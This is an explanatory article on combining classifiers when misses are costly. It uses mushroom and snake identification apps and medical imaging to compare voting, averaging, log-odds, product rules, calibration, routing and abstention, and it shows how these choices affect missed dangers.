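# Combining classifiers when a missed danger is costly: routing, confidence aggregation and veto rules

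## What is a classifier ensemble, and what counts as false reassurance?

A classifier assigns each input to one of a fixed list of classes. A spam filter sorts email into wanted and unwanted, and a phone app might sort photographs of mushrooms into species. A classifier ensemble is a group of classifiers that work on the same problem, together with a rule that combines their outputs into one verdict. Engineers build most ensembles to improve accuracy. A random forest takes a vote among many decision trees, each of which would be a fairly poor classifier alone. In safety work, designers often want the ensemble mainly to catch dangers that a single classifier would miss, and they will usually accept worse performance elsewhere to achieve this.

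Each classifier in the group is a member. The system includes the members, the rule that combines them, the thresholds, and any person who acts on the output. For example, a forager who photographs a mushroom, reads its name off the screen and cooks it for dinner is part of the system, and any harm happens when someone eats the meal.

### From a score to a verdict

Most classifiers compute a score for each class, typically between 0 and 1, and then turn the scores into an answer. When there are many classes, such as species, the answer is usually the class with the highest score. For a yes-or-no question such as "is this dangerous?", the designer picks a threshold, and the system treats every input with a danger score at or above it as dangerous. A mushroom with a danger score of 0.3 would be classified as harmless if the threshold were 0.5, but as dangerous if it were 0.2.

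Flora Incognita, an app that identifies plants, has two such cut-offs. If its best suggestion scores below 0.2, the app returns nothing, and between 0.2 and 0.7 it returns more than one suggestion, according to *Evaluating species identification apps as a tool for small plot-based surveys*, a study of plant apps in Alberta. The researchers left 209 images out of their accuracy count because a user in the field would have received no answer for them. Mushroom apps tend to compute a ranked list of probabilities but display only one name, according to the South Gippsland Sentinel-Times article *Mushroom foragers warned against using AI apps for identification*. The user therefore cannot tell a near-certain match from the best of several bad ones.

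A member's confidence is the score it attaches to its answer, and this score may not be reliable. A classifier is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that about 90% of the answers it gives with confidence 0.9 are correct, and about 60% of those with confidence 0.6. Developers' own claims are a poor guide to calibration. *Digital Health Apps and Web-Based Platforms to Support the Prevention and Management of Snakebite Envenoming*, a review of apps for people at risk of snakebite, lists one whose developers claimed an accuracy of more than 100% for each identification.

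Calibration also doesn't guarantee safety. If a perfectly calibrated app labels mushrooms "edible" with confidence 0.9, one in ten of those mushrooms is not edible. Whether that error rate is acceptable depends on how harmful it would be to eat one.

### Two errors with different prices

With only two classes, dangerous and harmless, a classifier can go wrong in two ways. A miss is a dangerous input classified as harmless. A false alarm is a harmless input classified as dangerous. Two standard measures go with them:

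- Sensitivity is the share of dangerous inputs that the classifier labels dangerous. A sensitivity of 90% means that it misses 10% of the dangers.
- Specificity is the share of harmless inputs that it labels harmless. A specificity of 95% means false alarms on 5% of the harmless inputs.

Lowering the threshold on the danger score catches more dangers but usually causes more false alarms, and raising it does the reverse. Reducing both missed dangers and false alarms therefore requires a better model or a second one with different strengths.

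How to make the trade depends on what each error costs, and mushrooms are a good case because the costs lie so far apart. The death cap, *Amanita phalloides*, contains amatoxins, which can destroy the liver. Hetter (2026), in *Amanita mushroom poisonings prompt concerns after deaths*, reported on an outbreak in Northern California with 39 cases of mushroom poisoning between November and March. Three patients needed liver transplants and four others died. Most of the 39 had eaten wild mushrooms that someone had foraged. Now take the opposite error, in which an app labels a perfectly good chanterelle as poisonous. The forager throws it away and eats something else. (Designers can write such a difference into the scoring of a classifier, as Picek and colleagues (2025) did in *FungiTastic*, a benchmark of mushroom photographs that charges 100 points for a poisonous species labelled edible and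 1 for the reverse.)

False alarms also do harm, though this is easy to miss until there are thousands of them. *Eating Mould, Is It Serious?* (Tahiti Infos, 2026) describes what happened at French poison centres after Google introduced AI-written summaries in its search results in July 2026. Worried people began to ring about yoghurt a day past its date, or a salad that had had a slug in it. Calls in July and August rose by 51% in Bordeaux and by 78% in Marseille. The head of the Paris centre said that in at least half the calls, people mentioned having consulted Google or a chatbot first, though this is an impression and not a controlled comparison. In Marseille, the same single line also serves emergency doctors who need an antidote for a patient in a coma. Enough false alarms can therefore delay the response to a real danger, so accepting more of them in order to miss fewer dangers can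 partly defeat its purpose.

### When a wrong answer becomes false reassurance

False reassurance is a user's mistaken belief that a danger is absent, caused by a classifier's miss. Toxicologists use the phrase. According to *Amatoxin Intoxication and Wild Mushroom Poisoning*, a clinical review, recognition apps may create false reassurance and so contribute to unsafe meals and delayed consultation. The delay matters because the person may already have eaten the mushroom. If they feel fine and the app has labelled it "edible", they have little reason to call anyone.

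The usual accuracy figures don't separate misses from other wrong answers. The snakebite review tested an app called Snake ID on 24 photographs, and the app named the right species in 2 of them. In 7 it named the wrong venomous species, which still warns the user. In 10 it missed the danger by labelling the snake nonvenomous. In the other 5 it detected no snake at all, which one user might take as a reason to try another photo and another as a sign that there is nothing to worry about. The low score of 2 out of 24 doesn't show that at least 10 of the errors, and perhaps 15, were dangerous.

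The same caution applies to the best-known test of mushroom apps. In *A comparison of the accuracy of mushroom identification applications using digital photographs* (2023), Hodgson, McKenzie, May and colleagues photographed 78 specimens that had reached a poisons centre and the botanic gardens in Victoria, Australia, in 2020 and 2021. An expert mycologist confirmed each species, and three researchers independently ran the photographs through three apps.

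| App | All specimens named correctly | Poisonous species | Death cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picture Mushroom | 49% | 44% | 60% |
| Mushroom Identificator | 35% | 30% | 67% |
| iNaturalist | 35% | 40% | 27% |

These rates measure how often the apps named a mushroom correctly. An app that mistook a death cap for another deadly *Amanita* would be marked wrong but would still warn the forager not to eat it, so the share of poisonous specimens that the apps called edible must be lower than the 56 to 70% they failed to name. The published summary does not give that share. The intervals around the figures are also very wide (0 to 95% for Picture Mushroom on poisonous species). Still, Hodgson and colleagues had seen poisonings rise after apps identified poisonous species as edible, and they concluded that the apps were not reliable enough to rule out exposure to a poisonous mushroom on their own.

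Those apps are now several years old. In more recent tests, the best tools identify species more accurately, but the rest vary widely. The South Gippsland Sentinel-Times described a study in the journal *npj Science of Food* of 12 identification tools, in which the best failed almost one time in seven and the worst more than nine times in ten. The company Quesma tested the chat models of September 2026 on 1,040 photographs of 55 European species, and the leader, Gemini 3.8 Flash, got the species right at the first guess 65% of the time. Quesma's testing also produced miss rates, which are more useful for judging false reassurance, and they were far too high for deciding what to eat. Centrum.cz reported in *A Chatbot Says the Mushroom Is Edible. Would You Really Trust It?* that even the best models classed 11 to 12% of the poisonous mushrooms as edible, and Grok 4.6 did so with 28%.

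Quesma then asked the models what an ordinary user would ask, "What mushroom is that?", and let them answer freely. Many of the replies it printed name an edible species for a poisonous mushroom, then tell the user not to rely on a photo to decide whether to eat it. Quesma picked these examples by hand, so they show that the pattern exists but not how common it is. The species name in such a reply is a miss, but whether the reply gives false reassurance depends on which part the reader acts on, and testing the model alone can't settle that.

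On 7 September 2026, at the start of the season when families tend ancestral graves in the hills, South Korea's Rural Development Administration and the Korea Forest Service told people to leave wild mushrooms alone. In *Wild Poisonous Mushrooms That Even 'GPT' Cannot Tell Apart*, Kim (2026) quoted the Administration's head of mushroom research, who said that nobody should judge edibility from past experience or generative AI's guidance alone. A Forest Service official gave almost identical advice in Segye Ilbo's *Watch Out for Wild Poisonous Mushrooms*.

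The figures behind the warning show a further problem that better image recognition would not solve. Of the 2,389 mushroom species native to the country, 418 are known to be edible and 249 are known to be poisonous. The edibility of the remaining 1,722 is unknown. An app that identified every one of these correctly would still have no basis for calling any of them harmless. If its designers class species "not known to be poisonous" as edible, the app will miss any that are poisonous.

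### Four things to do with more than one classifier

In the table above, Mushroom Identificator did worst on poisonous species as a whole but best on death caps. The intervals are so wide that this reversal may be luck, but patterns like it are a reason to consult more than one classifier. The classifiers' answers then have to be reconciled. Centrum.cz also described a test in which journalists gave six photographs to four chatbots, and all four agreed on only one. For a purple mushroom in moss, one chatbot answered wood blewit and three answered amethyst deceiver. These are different species but both count as edible, so a rule that combines names would find a conflict, while a rule that combines edibility verdicts would not.

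One way to combine classifiers is routing, which sends each input to one member and uses only that member's answer. A component called the router chooses the member, for example by passing anything that looks like an *Amanita* to a model trained on that genus.

Aggregation runs several members on the same input and combines their answers or confidences, for instance by voting or averaging. A single confident member then has less influence, whether it is right or wrong.

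Under a veto rule, a sufficiently strong sign of danger from any one classifier blocks a verdict of "harmless", whatever the others return. This can catch dangers the ensemble would otherwise miss, but it also lets one classifier's false alarm override all the others.

Abstention means declining to classify an input and passing it to a person or another process. Its value depends on how well that person or process handles the input. AI.Nature, another app in the snakebite review, returned no result for any of the 24 photographs, so it missed no dangers but was no help to anyone.

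### An invented example

Reports of real tests rarely include enough detail to compare these arrangements on equal terms, so a made-up case in which every number is known is useful. In this case, 9,800 of 10,000 inputs are harmless, 150 carry a common danger and 50 carry a rare one. Classifiers A and B are generalists that are good at detecting the common danger and poor at detecting the rare one. Classifier C is a specialist that is good at detecting the rare danger and poor at detecting the common one.

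| Member | Misses among the 150 common dangers | Misses among the 50 rare dangers | False alarms among the 9,800 harmless inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generalist A | 10% | 60% | 5% |
| Generalist B | 10% | 60% | 5% |
| Specialist C | 50% | 10% | 5% |

The analysis relies heavily on the assumption that the members' errors are independent within each kind of input. If A misses a particular rare danger, B is no more or less likely than usual to miss it too. This seldom holds for real models, whose errors tend to coincide, but it provides a simple baseline.

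On its own, A misses an average of 15 of the 150 common dangers (10%) and 30 of the 50 rare ones (60%), or 45 in total. It raises false alarms on 490 of the 9,800 harmless inputs (5%). Its sensitivity is 155 out of 200, or 77.5%, and its specificity is 95%.

Overall accuracy is nearly useless here. A gets 9,465 of the 10,000 inputs right, about 94.7%, but a program that labelled everything "harmless" would get 98% right and miss all 200 dangers.

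A returns "harmless" 9,355 times, and 45 of those verdicts (about one in 208) are false. Most users who rely on A will therefore find that it works well for them and have little reason to suspect that it misses 30 of the 50 rare dangers. Specialist C alone would miss only 5 of those 50, but it would also miss 75 of the common ones, for a total of 80.

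## How are the confidences of several models combined?

Specialist C seldom misses the rare danger and generalists A and B seldom miss the common one, so a natural approach is to run all three on every input and take a majority vote. The input is assigned to the class that more than half of the models choose. This relies on the models making different mistakes, so that two correct models can outvote one that is wrong.

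In the invented example, the vote reduces false alarms from 490 for any single member to about 71, because two members have to raise one on the same harmless input, which happens about 0.7% of the time. Misses fall much less, from 45 for A alone to about 35. The vote misses 15 common dangers, the same number as A, and about 20 of the 50 rare ones. C detects 45 of the rare dangers, but A and B outvote it on about 16 of them.

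A vote also discards each member's confidence. C's warning counts the same whether its danger score is 0.51 or 0.99. The other rules use the scores directly.

### Where the formulas come from

Kittler, Hatef and colleagues (1998), in *On Combining Classifiers*, showed that most of the common rules follow from one formula under different simplifying assumptions. Suppose that *R* members each examine a different kind of evidence about the same input, and that member *i* puts the probability of class *k* at $p_i(k)$. If the pieces of evidence are independent once the true class is known, Bayes' theorem makes the combined probability of class *k* proportional to

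$$\pi(k)^{-(R-1)} \prod_{i=1}^{R} p_i(k)$$

where $\pi(k)$ is the base rate, meaning the share of all inputs that belong to the class. This is the product rule. Each member's probability already includes the base rate, so the formula divides out the extra copies. Many applications assume that the classes are equally common, drop the base rate and rescale the products so that they add up to 1.

The other rules are approximations to this one. If the evidence is so noisy that every member's probabilities stay close to the base rates, the product turns into a sum. With equally common classes, the sum rule picks the class with the highest average probability:

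$$\bar{p}(k) = \frac{1}{R}\sum_{i=1}^{R} p_i(k)$$

The median rule uses the median instead of the average, so one extreme score cannot move the result far. The maximum rule uses the highest single probability, which with two classes means following the most confident member. Majority vote rounds each member's probabilities to 0 or 1 before adding them.

Averaged log-odds is a further option. The log-odds of a probability *p* is $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, which is 0 at a probability of 0.5 and grows without limit as *p* approaches 1. The rule averages the members' log-odds and converts the result back:

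$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = \frac{1}{R}\sum_{i=1}^{R} \ln\frac{p_i}{1-p_i}$$

Neyman and Roughgarden (2022), in *No-Regret Learning with Unbounded Losses*, explained the appeal of averaging log-odds with two forecasters, one of whom puts an event at 0.1% and the other at 50%. The plain average of their probabilities is about 25%, while averaging their log-odds gives about 3%. The lower figure is more sensible if both forecasters are well calibrated, because the first must have strong evidence against the event and the second has none either way.

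With two equally common classes, the product rule adds the members' log-odds, whereas this rule averages them. Three members at 0.80 produce 0.80 under averaged log-odds and 0.98 under the product. *Confidence Composition for Multiagent Language Model Systems* (2026) draws a similar contrast between plain averaging, which returns a compromise, and product-based rules, which raise confidence when the members agree. The higher figure is justified if the three members relied on separate evidence of danger, but if they are near copies given the same photograph, the product counts the same evidence three times.

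### One input under six rules

Three members give a poisonous mushroom danger scores of 0.30, 0.20 and 0.95. The first column of results below shows what each rule produces from these scores, with equally common classes and a threshold of 0.5. In the second column, the member that gave 0.20 makes a worse mistake and gives 0.02 instead. In the third, one member gives 0.02 and the other two are right.

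| Rule | 0.30, 0.20, 0.95 | 0.30, 0.02, 0.95 | 0.70, 0.80, 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | harmless (1 of 3) | harmless (1 of 3) | dangerous (2 of 3) |
| Median | harmless (0.30) | harmless (0.30) | dangerous (0.70) |
| Plain average | harmless (0.483) | harmless (0.42) | dangerous (0.51) |
| Averaged log-odds | dangerous (0.56) | harmless (0.35) | harmless (0.37) |
| Normalised product | dangerous (0.67) | harmless (0.14) | harmless (0.16) |
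| Most confident member | dangerous (0.95) | harmless (0.02) | harmless (0.02) |

Averaged log-odds, the product and the most-confident-member rule catch the danger in the first case because they weight the 0.95 heavily, but this also means one confident mistake is enough to reverse all three. Majority vote and the median ignore how extreme a score is, so they catch the danger when two members detect it but not when only one does. The plain average gives the same decisions as these two here, though only narrowly in the third case.

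The label depends on the threshold as well as the rule. A threshold of 0.5 makes sense if a miss and a false alarm are equally harmful. At 0.2, the plain average and averaged log-odds would label the mushroom dangerous in all three cases, while the product and the most confident member would still miss it in the last two.

The assumption that the classes are equally common also strongly affects the result. If only 2% of inputs are dangerous, as in the invented example, and the members' scores reflect this, then even a score of 0.20 is ten times the base rate and counts as evidence of danger. The full product formula would combine the original three scores into a probability above 0.999. That figure assumes that the evidence is independent, which is doubtful for three models that examine the same picture, but leaving out the base rate can clearly distort the result.

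### What happened in the first experiments

Kittler and colleagues tried the rules on two tasks. In the first, they checked the claimed identities of 37 people using a frontal photograph, a profile and a voice recording. They measured the equal error rate, the error rate at the threshold where the system turns away genuine users as often as it admits impostors. In the second, four classifiers read 2,213 handwritten digits from envelopes.

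| Rule | Identity: equal error rate | Digits: read correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Best single member | 1.4% | 94.8% |
| Plain average | 0.7% | 98.1% |
| Median | 1.2% | 98.2% |
| Majority vote | – | 98.0% |
| Product | 1.4% | 84.7% |
| Maximum | 12.2% | 93.9% |

The product rule classified fewer digits correctly than any single member did. One classifier sometimes gave the correct digit a probability of zero while others put it near 1, which made the product zero. Kittler and colleagues also showed that an error $e_i$ in each member's probability $p_i$ multiplies the product by about $1 + \sum e_i/p_i$ and the sum by $1 + \sum e_i/\sum p_i$. In the mushroom example, the fall from 0.20 to 0.02 removes 90% of the product for "dangerous" but only 12% of the sum.

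Other results do not clearly favour averaging. Van Breukelen, Duin and colleagues (1998), in *Handwritten digit recognition by combined classifiers*, got their best results from the mean, the median and the product, and the product was best for combining linear classifiers. Alexandre, Campilho and Kamel (2001), in *On combining classifiers using sum and product rules*, proved that arithmetic and geometric means always give the same decision with two classes and two members, so for two-class problems the choice matters only in larger ensembles.

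In digit reading, every error also counts as equally bad. Averaging gave the wrong digit in 43 cases in Kittler's test, and in 30 of those at least one member had read the digit correctly. This is reasonable for envelopes, because averaging corrects many other errors. It would be much harder to accept if the only member to recognise a death cap were outvoted.

### Weights and stacking

A weighted average replaces the equal shares with weights $w_i$ that add up to 1, so that $p = \sum w_i p_i$. Designers usually give more weight to members with better records. If the third member in the mushroom example has a weight of 0.4 and the others 0.3 each, the average rises from 0.483 to 0.53 and the verdict becomes "dangerous". A single weight per member is poorly suited to a specialist, which should have more influence on some classes than on others. *OPERA* (2026), a system for analysing biomedical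 images, therefore gives each member a separate weight for each class, based on how well the member separates that class from the rest.

Stacking trains a second model to turn the members' outputs into a verdict. Kittler and colleagues mention the idea briefly and cite Wolpert's 1992 paper *Stacked Generalization*. A simple version fits the numbers *b* and $w_i$ in

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = b + \sum_{i=1}^{R} w_i \ln\frac{p_i}{1-p_i}$$

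to labelled examples. With *b* at 0, setting every weight to $1/R$ recovers averaged log-odds, and setting every weight to 1 recovers the product with equally common classes. A more flexible second model could learn that a high score from specialist C deserves attention even when A and B give low ones.

The members must not have trained on these examples, since models tend to be unusually confident and accurate on their own training data. The second model is hard to train when dangers are rare. If 50 in every 10,000 inputs are dangerous, a set of 1,000 examples would contain about five dangerous ones, and a second model trained for overall accuracy would lose very little accuracy by missing them.

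### Making the scores comparable

Every rule that uses the size of a score assumes that 0.95 from one member means the same as 0.95 from another, but this isn't guaranteed. Of two equally accurate models, one may give scores near 0 and 1 while the other gives scores between 0.3 and 0.7. The first would then dominate an average of log-odds or a product of scores, and it would decide nearly every case under the most-confident-member rule.

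Calibration is the usual remedy. Engineers run a member on labelled inputs kept out of its training, compare its scores with how often it was right, and fit a correction. The most common correction is temperature scaling, which divides the model's raw scores by a number *T* before turning them into probabilities. A *T* above 1 lowers the model's confidence, and a *T* below 1 raises it. Fredsgaard and Schmidt (2025), in *On Joint Regularization and Calibration in Deep Ensembles*, chose the *T* that gave the true labels of the held-out inputs the highest probability. Isotonic regression instead fits a rising step function from score to observed frequency. *OPERA* more crudely gives each member one of a few preset temperatures, such as 1.5 if it seems overconfident or 0.7 if it seems underconfident.

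With two classes, the raw score is the log-odds, which calibration divides by *T*. Suppose the third member in the mushroom example is overconfident and needs a *T* of 2. Its 0.95 becomes 0.81. Averaged log-odds then falls from 0.56 to 0.44 and the product from 0.67 to 0.32, so both rules switch to "harmless" even though the mushroom is poisonous. Calibration made the scores more accurate on average but produced a miss in this case, which a threshold of 0.2 would have prevented.

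Temperature scaling doesn't change the order of a single model's uncertainty scores, as *Don't Collapse Your Features* (2026) notes. It therefore can't fix a model that gives death caps lower danger scores than chanterelles. In an ensemble, giving each model its own temperature changes how much each one counts towards the combined score, and so can change which inputs score highest.

The standard measure of success is expected calibration error, which is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across groups of answers with similar confidence, weighted by group size. A low value can hide poor calibration in a rare class. In the invented example, the 50 rare dangers can shift this average by at most half a percentage point, however wrong their scores are. *Reliability-Aware Hybrid-K Ensemble Selection for Cervical Cytology Classification* (2026) therefore also measured the error in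 the worst class when choosing models to classify cervical cells. The chosen ensemble had an overall error of 0.0039, but 0.0186 in its worst class, even after a 36% reduction. For a safety system, the error for the dangerous class would be more useful, whether or not that class is the worst.

### Calibrated members can form a badly calibrated ensemble

Calibrating every member doesn't calibrate the combination. Ranjan and Gneiting (2010), in *Combining probability forecasts*, proved that any non-trivial weighted average of distinct, calibrated forecasts is itself uncalibrated. Suppose half of all inputs are dangerous, and two calibrated members with independent evidence both return 0.80. Their combined evidence puts the true probability of danger at about 0.94, but the average is still 0.80. The error grows with the members' disagreement, according to *A Kernel Score Perspective on Forecast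 Disagreement and the Linear Pool* (2024). *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores* (2026) includes stacking among the methods that generally fail to preserve calibration.

Averaging the confidences of well-calibrated models makes the ensemble less confident than it should be. The review *Forecast combinations* (2022) reports that this reduction in confidence can help when the models are overconfident.

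One way to adjust a combined probability is to push it away from 0.5, which forecasters call extremizing. *Combining Probability Forecasts and Understanding Probability Extremizing through Information Diversity* (2015) shows that, for one type of combined forecast, a small push is more likely to help than to hurt. But extremizing can be risky when missing a danger would do serious harm. For example, doubling the log-odds of a danger score of 0.25 lowers the score to 0.10. An input that a threshold of 0.2 would have stopped then passes, unless the designer lowers the threshold too.

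Another response is to calibrate the ensemble as a whole. Fredsgaard and Schmidt compared setting a separate temperature for each member with setting one for the whole ensemble, using four standard datasets (images, molecules, land-cover records and news articles). For the image classifiers, separate temperatures improved the members' calibration but worsened the ensemble's. The shared temperature improved the ensemble's calibration on three of the datasets but could harm it on the molecules. They prefer the shared temperature but describe the gains as often modest.

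Other recent results are similarly mixed. *On the Calibration of Crowdsourcing Aggregators* (2026) examined 39 datasets labelled by groups of people, as well as groups of language models, and found that majority vote was underconfident while methods that estimate each labeller's reliability were overconfident. *VoirDire* (2026) calibrated the scores of language models acting as judges before combining them. This helped every combination rule on one dataset of reviews, but on another, from Yelp, it helped two rules and made four worse, including the plain average. Designers therefore have to test the combined output, since calibration may not help a particular ensemble.

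### Unfamiliar inputs

Good calibration on a held-out set only shows that an ensemble is well calibrated on similar inputs. If a mushroom app was calibrated on European photographs, its confidence is unreliable for a Californian species that looks like an edible European one.

McAfee and Barnes (2025), in *Am I Confused or Is This Confusing?*, studied this problem using forecasts of El Niño, the periodic warming of the tropical Pacific. They trained ensembles of 100 neural networks on simulated climate data to predict which of four phases the Pacific would be in, up to two years ahead. One ensemble was trained only on the years 1850 to 1949. On data similar to the training data, the individual networks were well calibrated. Their average was more accurate than any single network but underconfident at short range. Applying a temperature to the average fixed this.

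They then ran the ensembles on simulated data up to 2098, in which climate change had altered how the ocean and winds vary. The predictions got worse and the ensemble members disagreed more, but the individual networks became slightly more confident in forecasts more than about ten months ahead. No temperature fitted to the old data could have corrected this, because confidence rose as accuracy fell.

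### Disagreement as a reason to abstain

The rise in disagreement is useful because an average can't distinguish between two different situations. Scores of 0.30, 0.20 and 0.95 have the same average as 0.48, 0.48 and 0.49. In the first case, at least one member is badly wrong. In the second, the photograph is ambiguous to all three, perhaps because it doesn't show the base of the stem, and a better photograph may help. The standard deviation, which measures how far the scores spread around their average, is 0.33 in the first case and less than 0.01 in the second.

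A system can abstain when this spread exceeds a limit. If misses are the main concern, it makes sense to apply the limit only to verdicts of "harmless". The mushroom with scores of 0.30, 0.20 and 0.95 would have counted as harmless under the plain average, but this check would send it to an expert.

The models must differ for this to work, but they can share the same design. *Don't Collapse Your Features* uses five copies of one network that differ only in their random starting points, and adds up the variances of their class probabilities to get an uncertainty score.

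Disagreement is also an imperfect guide to error. In the El Niño study, disagreement rose by similar amounts whatever phase the Pacific started in, but accuracy fell most for forecasts that started from La Niña, the cool phase. McAfee and Barnes concluded that disagreement can signal a harmful change in the inputs but can't predict how large the errors will be. It also can't reveal an error that all the members share, such as when all three give a death cap a score of 0.02.

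### Learning when to abstain

Setting a limit by hand requires deciding how much disagreement is too much and how to weigh it against confidence. *DEGRE* (Hong, Bach and colleagues, 2026) trains a small neural network, called a gate, to do this for medical images. The system averages the probabilities of three or five classifiers, then computes two numbers for each image, one for the ensemble's confidence and one intended to capture disagreement. The gate learns from held-out images labelled by whether the ensemble's answer was right, and it estimates the probability that a new answer is wrong. If that probability is above a threshold, the system rejects the image and leaves it to a doctor. Hong and colleagues chose the threshold to balance 99% accuracy on the accepted images against a rejection rate of 5%, with a penalty for poor calibration.

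They tested DEGRE on twelve sets of X-rays, CT scans and MRI scans. Their main measure was the area under the risk-coverage curve, which averages the error rate on accepted images over all possible rejection rates, so lower is better. DEGRE reduced it by 68.2% on average compared with a standard ensemble that rejects images on confidence alone. The paper prints detailed results for six of the datasets, including these three for ensembles of five:

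| Dataset | Risk-coverage area, standard → DEGRE | Accuracy on accepted images | Images rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-QU-Ex (chest X-rays) | 0.0009 → 0.0008 | 99.7% → 99.8% | 9.5% → 4.3% |
| Intracranial haemorrhage (CT) | 0.0221 → 0.0043 | 94.8% → 95.4% | 4.6% → 7.4% |
| Head CT haemorrhage | 0.0334 → 0.0089 | 92.0% → 92.9% | 16.7% → 6.7% |

On the chest X-rays, DEGRE kept almost the same accuracy while sending fewer than half as many images to a doctor. The haemorrhage results are weaker than they look in the first column. Accuracy on accepted scans was well below the 99% target, and the Head CT percentages are consistent with a test set of only 30 scans, in which each method got two of the accepted scans wrong.

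It is also unclear how much disagreement contributed. The abstract describes the second signal as variance, but the formula in the paper is the entropy of the averaged prediction, which measures how evenly that average is spread over the classes. If the members have equal weights, scores of 0.30, 0.20 and 0.95 produce the same entropy as 0.48, 0.48 and 0.49. With two classes, entropy adds no information to the averaged confidence, because either can be calculated from the other. Unless the code used a different measure, the gate received no information about whether the members disagreed. Hong and colleagues also tried combining confidence and disagreement with a fixed formula, which improved the risk-coverage area on Head CT from 0.0334 to 0.0282 but worsened it on a set of COVID-19 scans from 0.0058 to 0.0081.

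Like calibration, the gate depends on its held-out set, and Hong and colleagues acknowledge that a change in the kind of images it receives could harm its performance. They don't report how many of the errors on accepted images were misses. The risk-coverage area counts an overlooked haemorrhage the same as a false alarm, so a lower value could come entirely from removing false alarms.

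## What changes when each input goes to one expert instead?

In the invented example, generalists A and B often outvote specialist C on the rare dangers that C detects well. An obvious remedy is to route each input to one classifier, so that C alone would answer when the danger is of the rare kind and A alone would answer otherwise.

The router has to choose a member before the input's class is known. This is difficult because a router that could always recognise a rare danger would already have solved most of the classification problem. Designs differ mainly in the information the router uses, which may be the input alone, each member's past record on similar inputs, the confidence of a member that runs first, or an estimate of whether a person would do better.

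### A gate that uses only the input

Routing on the input alone goes back to the mixture of experts, which Jacobs, Jordan, Nowlan and Hinton proposed in 1991. Bause, Niederle and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Systems are Mixtures of Experts*, describe it as a set of models that each take responsibility for a different region of the inputs, plus a gating network that decides from the input which of them to trust. In a mushroom app, it could work like this:

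1. The gate, usually a much smaller model than the experts, processes the photograph and gives each expert a weight. The weights add up to 1.
2. Under hard routing, the app runs only the expert with the highest weight. Under soft routing, it runs several experts and averages their scores using the weights.
3. The app compares the resulting danger score with its threshold.

Soft routing is a weighted average whose weights change with each input. Hard routing departs further from aggregation, because the experts the gate doesn't select never process the photograph.

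### The miss rate of a routed system

With hard routing, each member's misses count only for the inputs that reach it. The miss rate of the system is therefore a sum over the members:

$$\text{miss rate} = \sum_{i} P(\text{sent to } i \mid \text{dangerous}) \times P(i \text{ misses} \mid \text{dangerous, sent to } i)$$

Suppose a router in the invented example chooses between A and C. It sends 90% of the common dangers to A and 80% of the rare ones to C, and the rest go to the other of the two. A then receives 135 common and 10 rare dangers and misses 19.5 of these 145 on average. C receives 15 common and 40 rare dangers and misses 11.5 of these 55. Putting these numbers into the formula gives

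$$\frac{145}{200}\times\frac{19.5}{145}+\frac{55}{200}\times\frac{11.5}{55}=\frac{31}{200}=15.5\%$$

A misses 13% of the dangers routed to it, but would miss 22.5% if it received all of them. For C, the figures are 21% and 40%. Both models miss a smaller share under routing because most inputs go to the model that handles them better.

This table compares the router with the other arrangements. Each member raises false alarms on 5% of harmless inputs, so every version of the router does too.

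| Arrangement | Common dangers missed | Rare dangers missed | Total misses | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A alone | 15 | 30 | 45 | 490 |
| Majority vote of A, B and C | 15 | 20.4 | 35.4 | 71 |
| Router, 80% of rare dangers reach C | 21 | 10 | 31 | 490 |
| Router, 30% of rare dangers reach C | 21 | 22.5 | 43.5 | 490 |
| Perfect router | 15 | 5 | 20 | 490 |

The 80% router misses slightly fewer dangers than the vote but raises nearly seven times as many false alarms, because no second member has to confirm a warning. Comparing misses alone overstates the router's advantage, since a designer who could tolerate its 490 false alarms could also lower the vote's thresholds to catch more dangers.

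The router's advantage also disappears quickly if it gets worse at recognising rare dangers. It has to send at least 62% of them to C to miss fewer dangers than the vote does. Below 24%, it misses more than A would alone, because it also sends 15 common dangers to C, which is bad at detecting common ones.

The router's own accuracy would barely reflect this. When the share of rare dangers reaching C falls from 80% to 30%, only 25 of the 10,000 inputs go to a different member. The router's accuracy therefore changes by only a quarter of a percentage point, but misses rise by 12.5, or 40%. As with stacking, training for overall accuracy does little to make the router recognise the rare dangers.

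The calculation assumes that misrouted inputs are no harder to classify than the others, which is probably optimistic. A death cap that has lost its ring and is half covered in leaves could confuse both the router and the model that receives the photograph.

### Outvoted or never consulted

Voting and routing can both miss dangers that C would catch alone. Under majority vote, A and B outvote C on about 16 rare dangers that it detected. The 80% router sends 10 rare dangers to A, which misses 6, about 5 of which C would have caught. With the 30% router, A misses about 19 rare dangers that C would have caught, so a poor router loses more of them than the vote does.

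Routing errors are also harder to find than voting errors. If A and B outvote C, the system has all three scores on record, and a check for disagreement can pass the input to a person. If the router sends the input to A instead of C, the system records only A's "harmless" verdict, which looks like any other. To find such errors, a developer has to run the other members on some of the inputs or wait until someone reports harm.

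### Letting confidence choose the expert

Nobody knows in advance which member is most competent on a given input, so many designs use the members' confidence in place of competence. Bause and colleagues worked out when this is better than a fixed average. They measured error with the Brier score, the sum of the squared differences between a model's probabilities and the truth (1 for the correct class and 0 for the others), so lower scores are better.

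Their analysis starts from an identity for weighted averages. If member *j* has weight $a_j$ and expected error $r_j$ on an input, the error of the average is

$$\sum_j a_j r_j - D$$

where *D* measures how far the members' predictions spread around their average. Averaging thus benefits from disagreement, since errors in different directions partly cancel. Hard routing uses a single prediction and gives up this benefit. In return, it can avoid members that are bad at the input in question.

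Routing to the most confident member also has a cost that they call regret. This is the error of the member that the router chose minus the error of the best member available for that input. If confidence always identifies the best member, the regret is zero. Confidence routing beats a fixed average when

$$\text{average member's error} - \text{best member's error} > \text{regret} + D$$

with each term averaged over all inputs.

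In one of the cases they analysed, each expert is informative in one region of the inputs and uninformative elsewhere. For example, with three experts and two classes, each expert might give the correct class a probability of 0.9 on its own third of the inputs and 0.5 on the rest. Averaging the experts then gives the correct class a probability of about 0.63 on every input. By their formula, a router has a better Brier score than the average as long as it chooses an uninformative expert less than about 52% of the time.

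This limit is surprisingly generous, and it shows why the Brier score is a poor guide to misses. At a threshold of 0.5, the average gets every input right, because 0.63 is above the threshold. A router that errs on 40% of inputs returns an uninformative 0.5 for them, yet it still has the better Brier score. Bause and colleagues point out that the average's top answer is correct in this case, only less certain.

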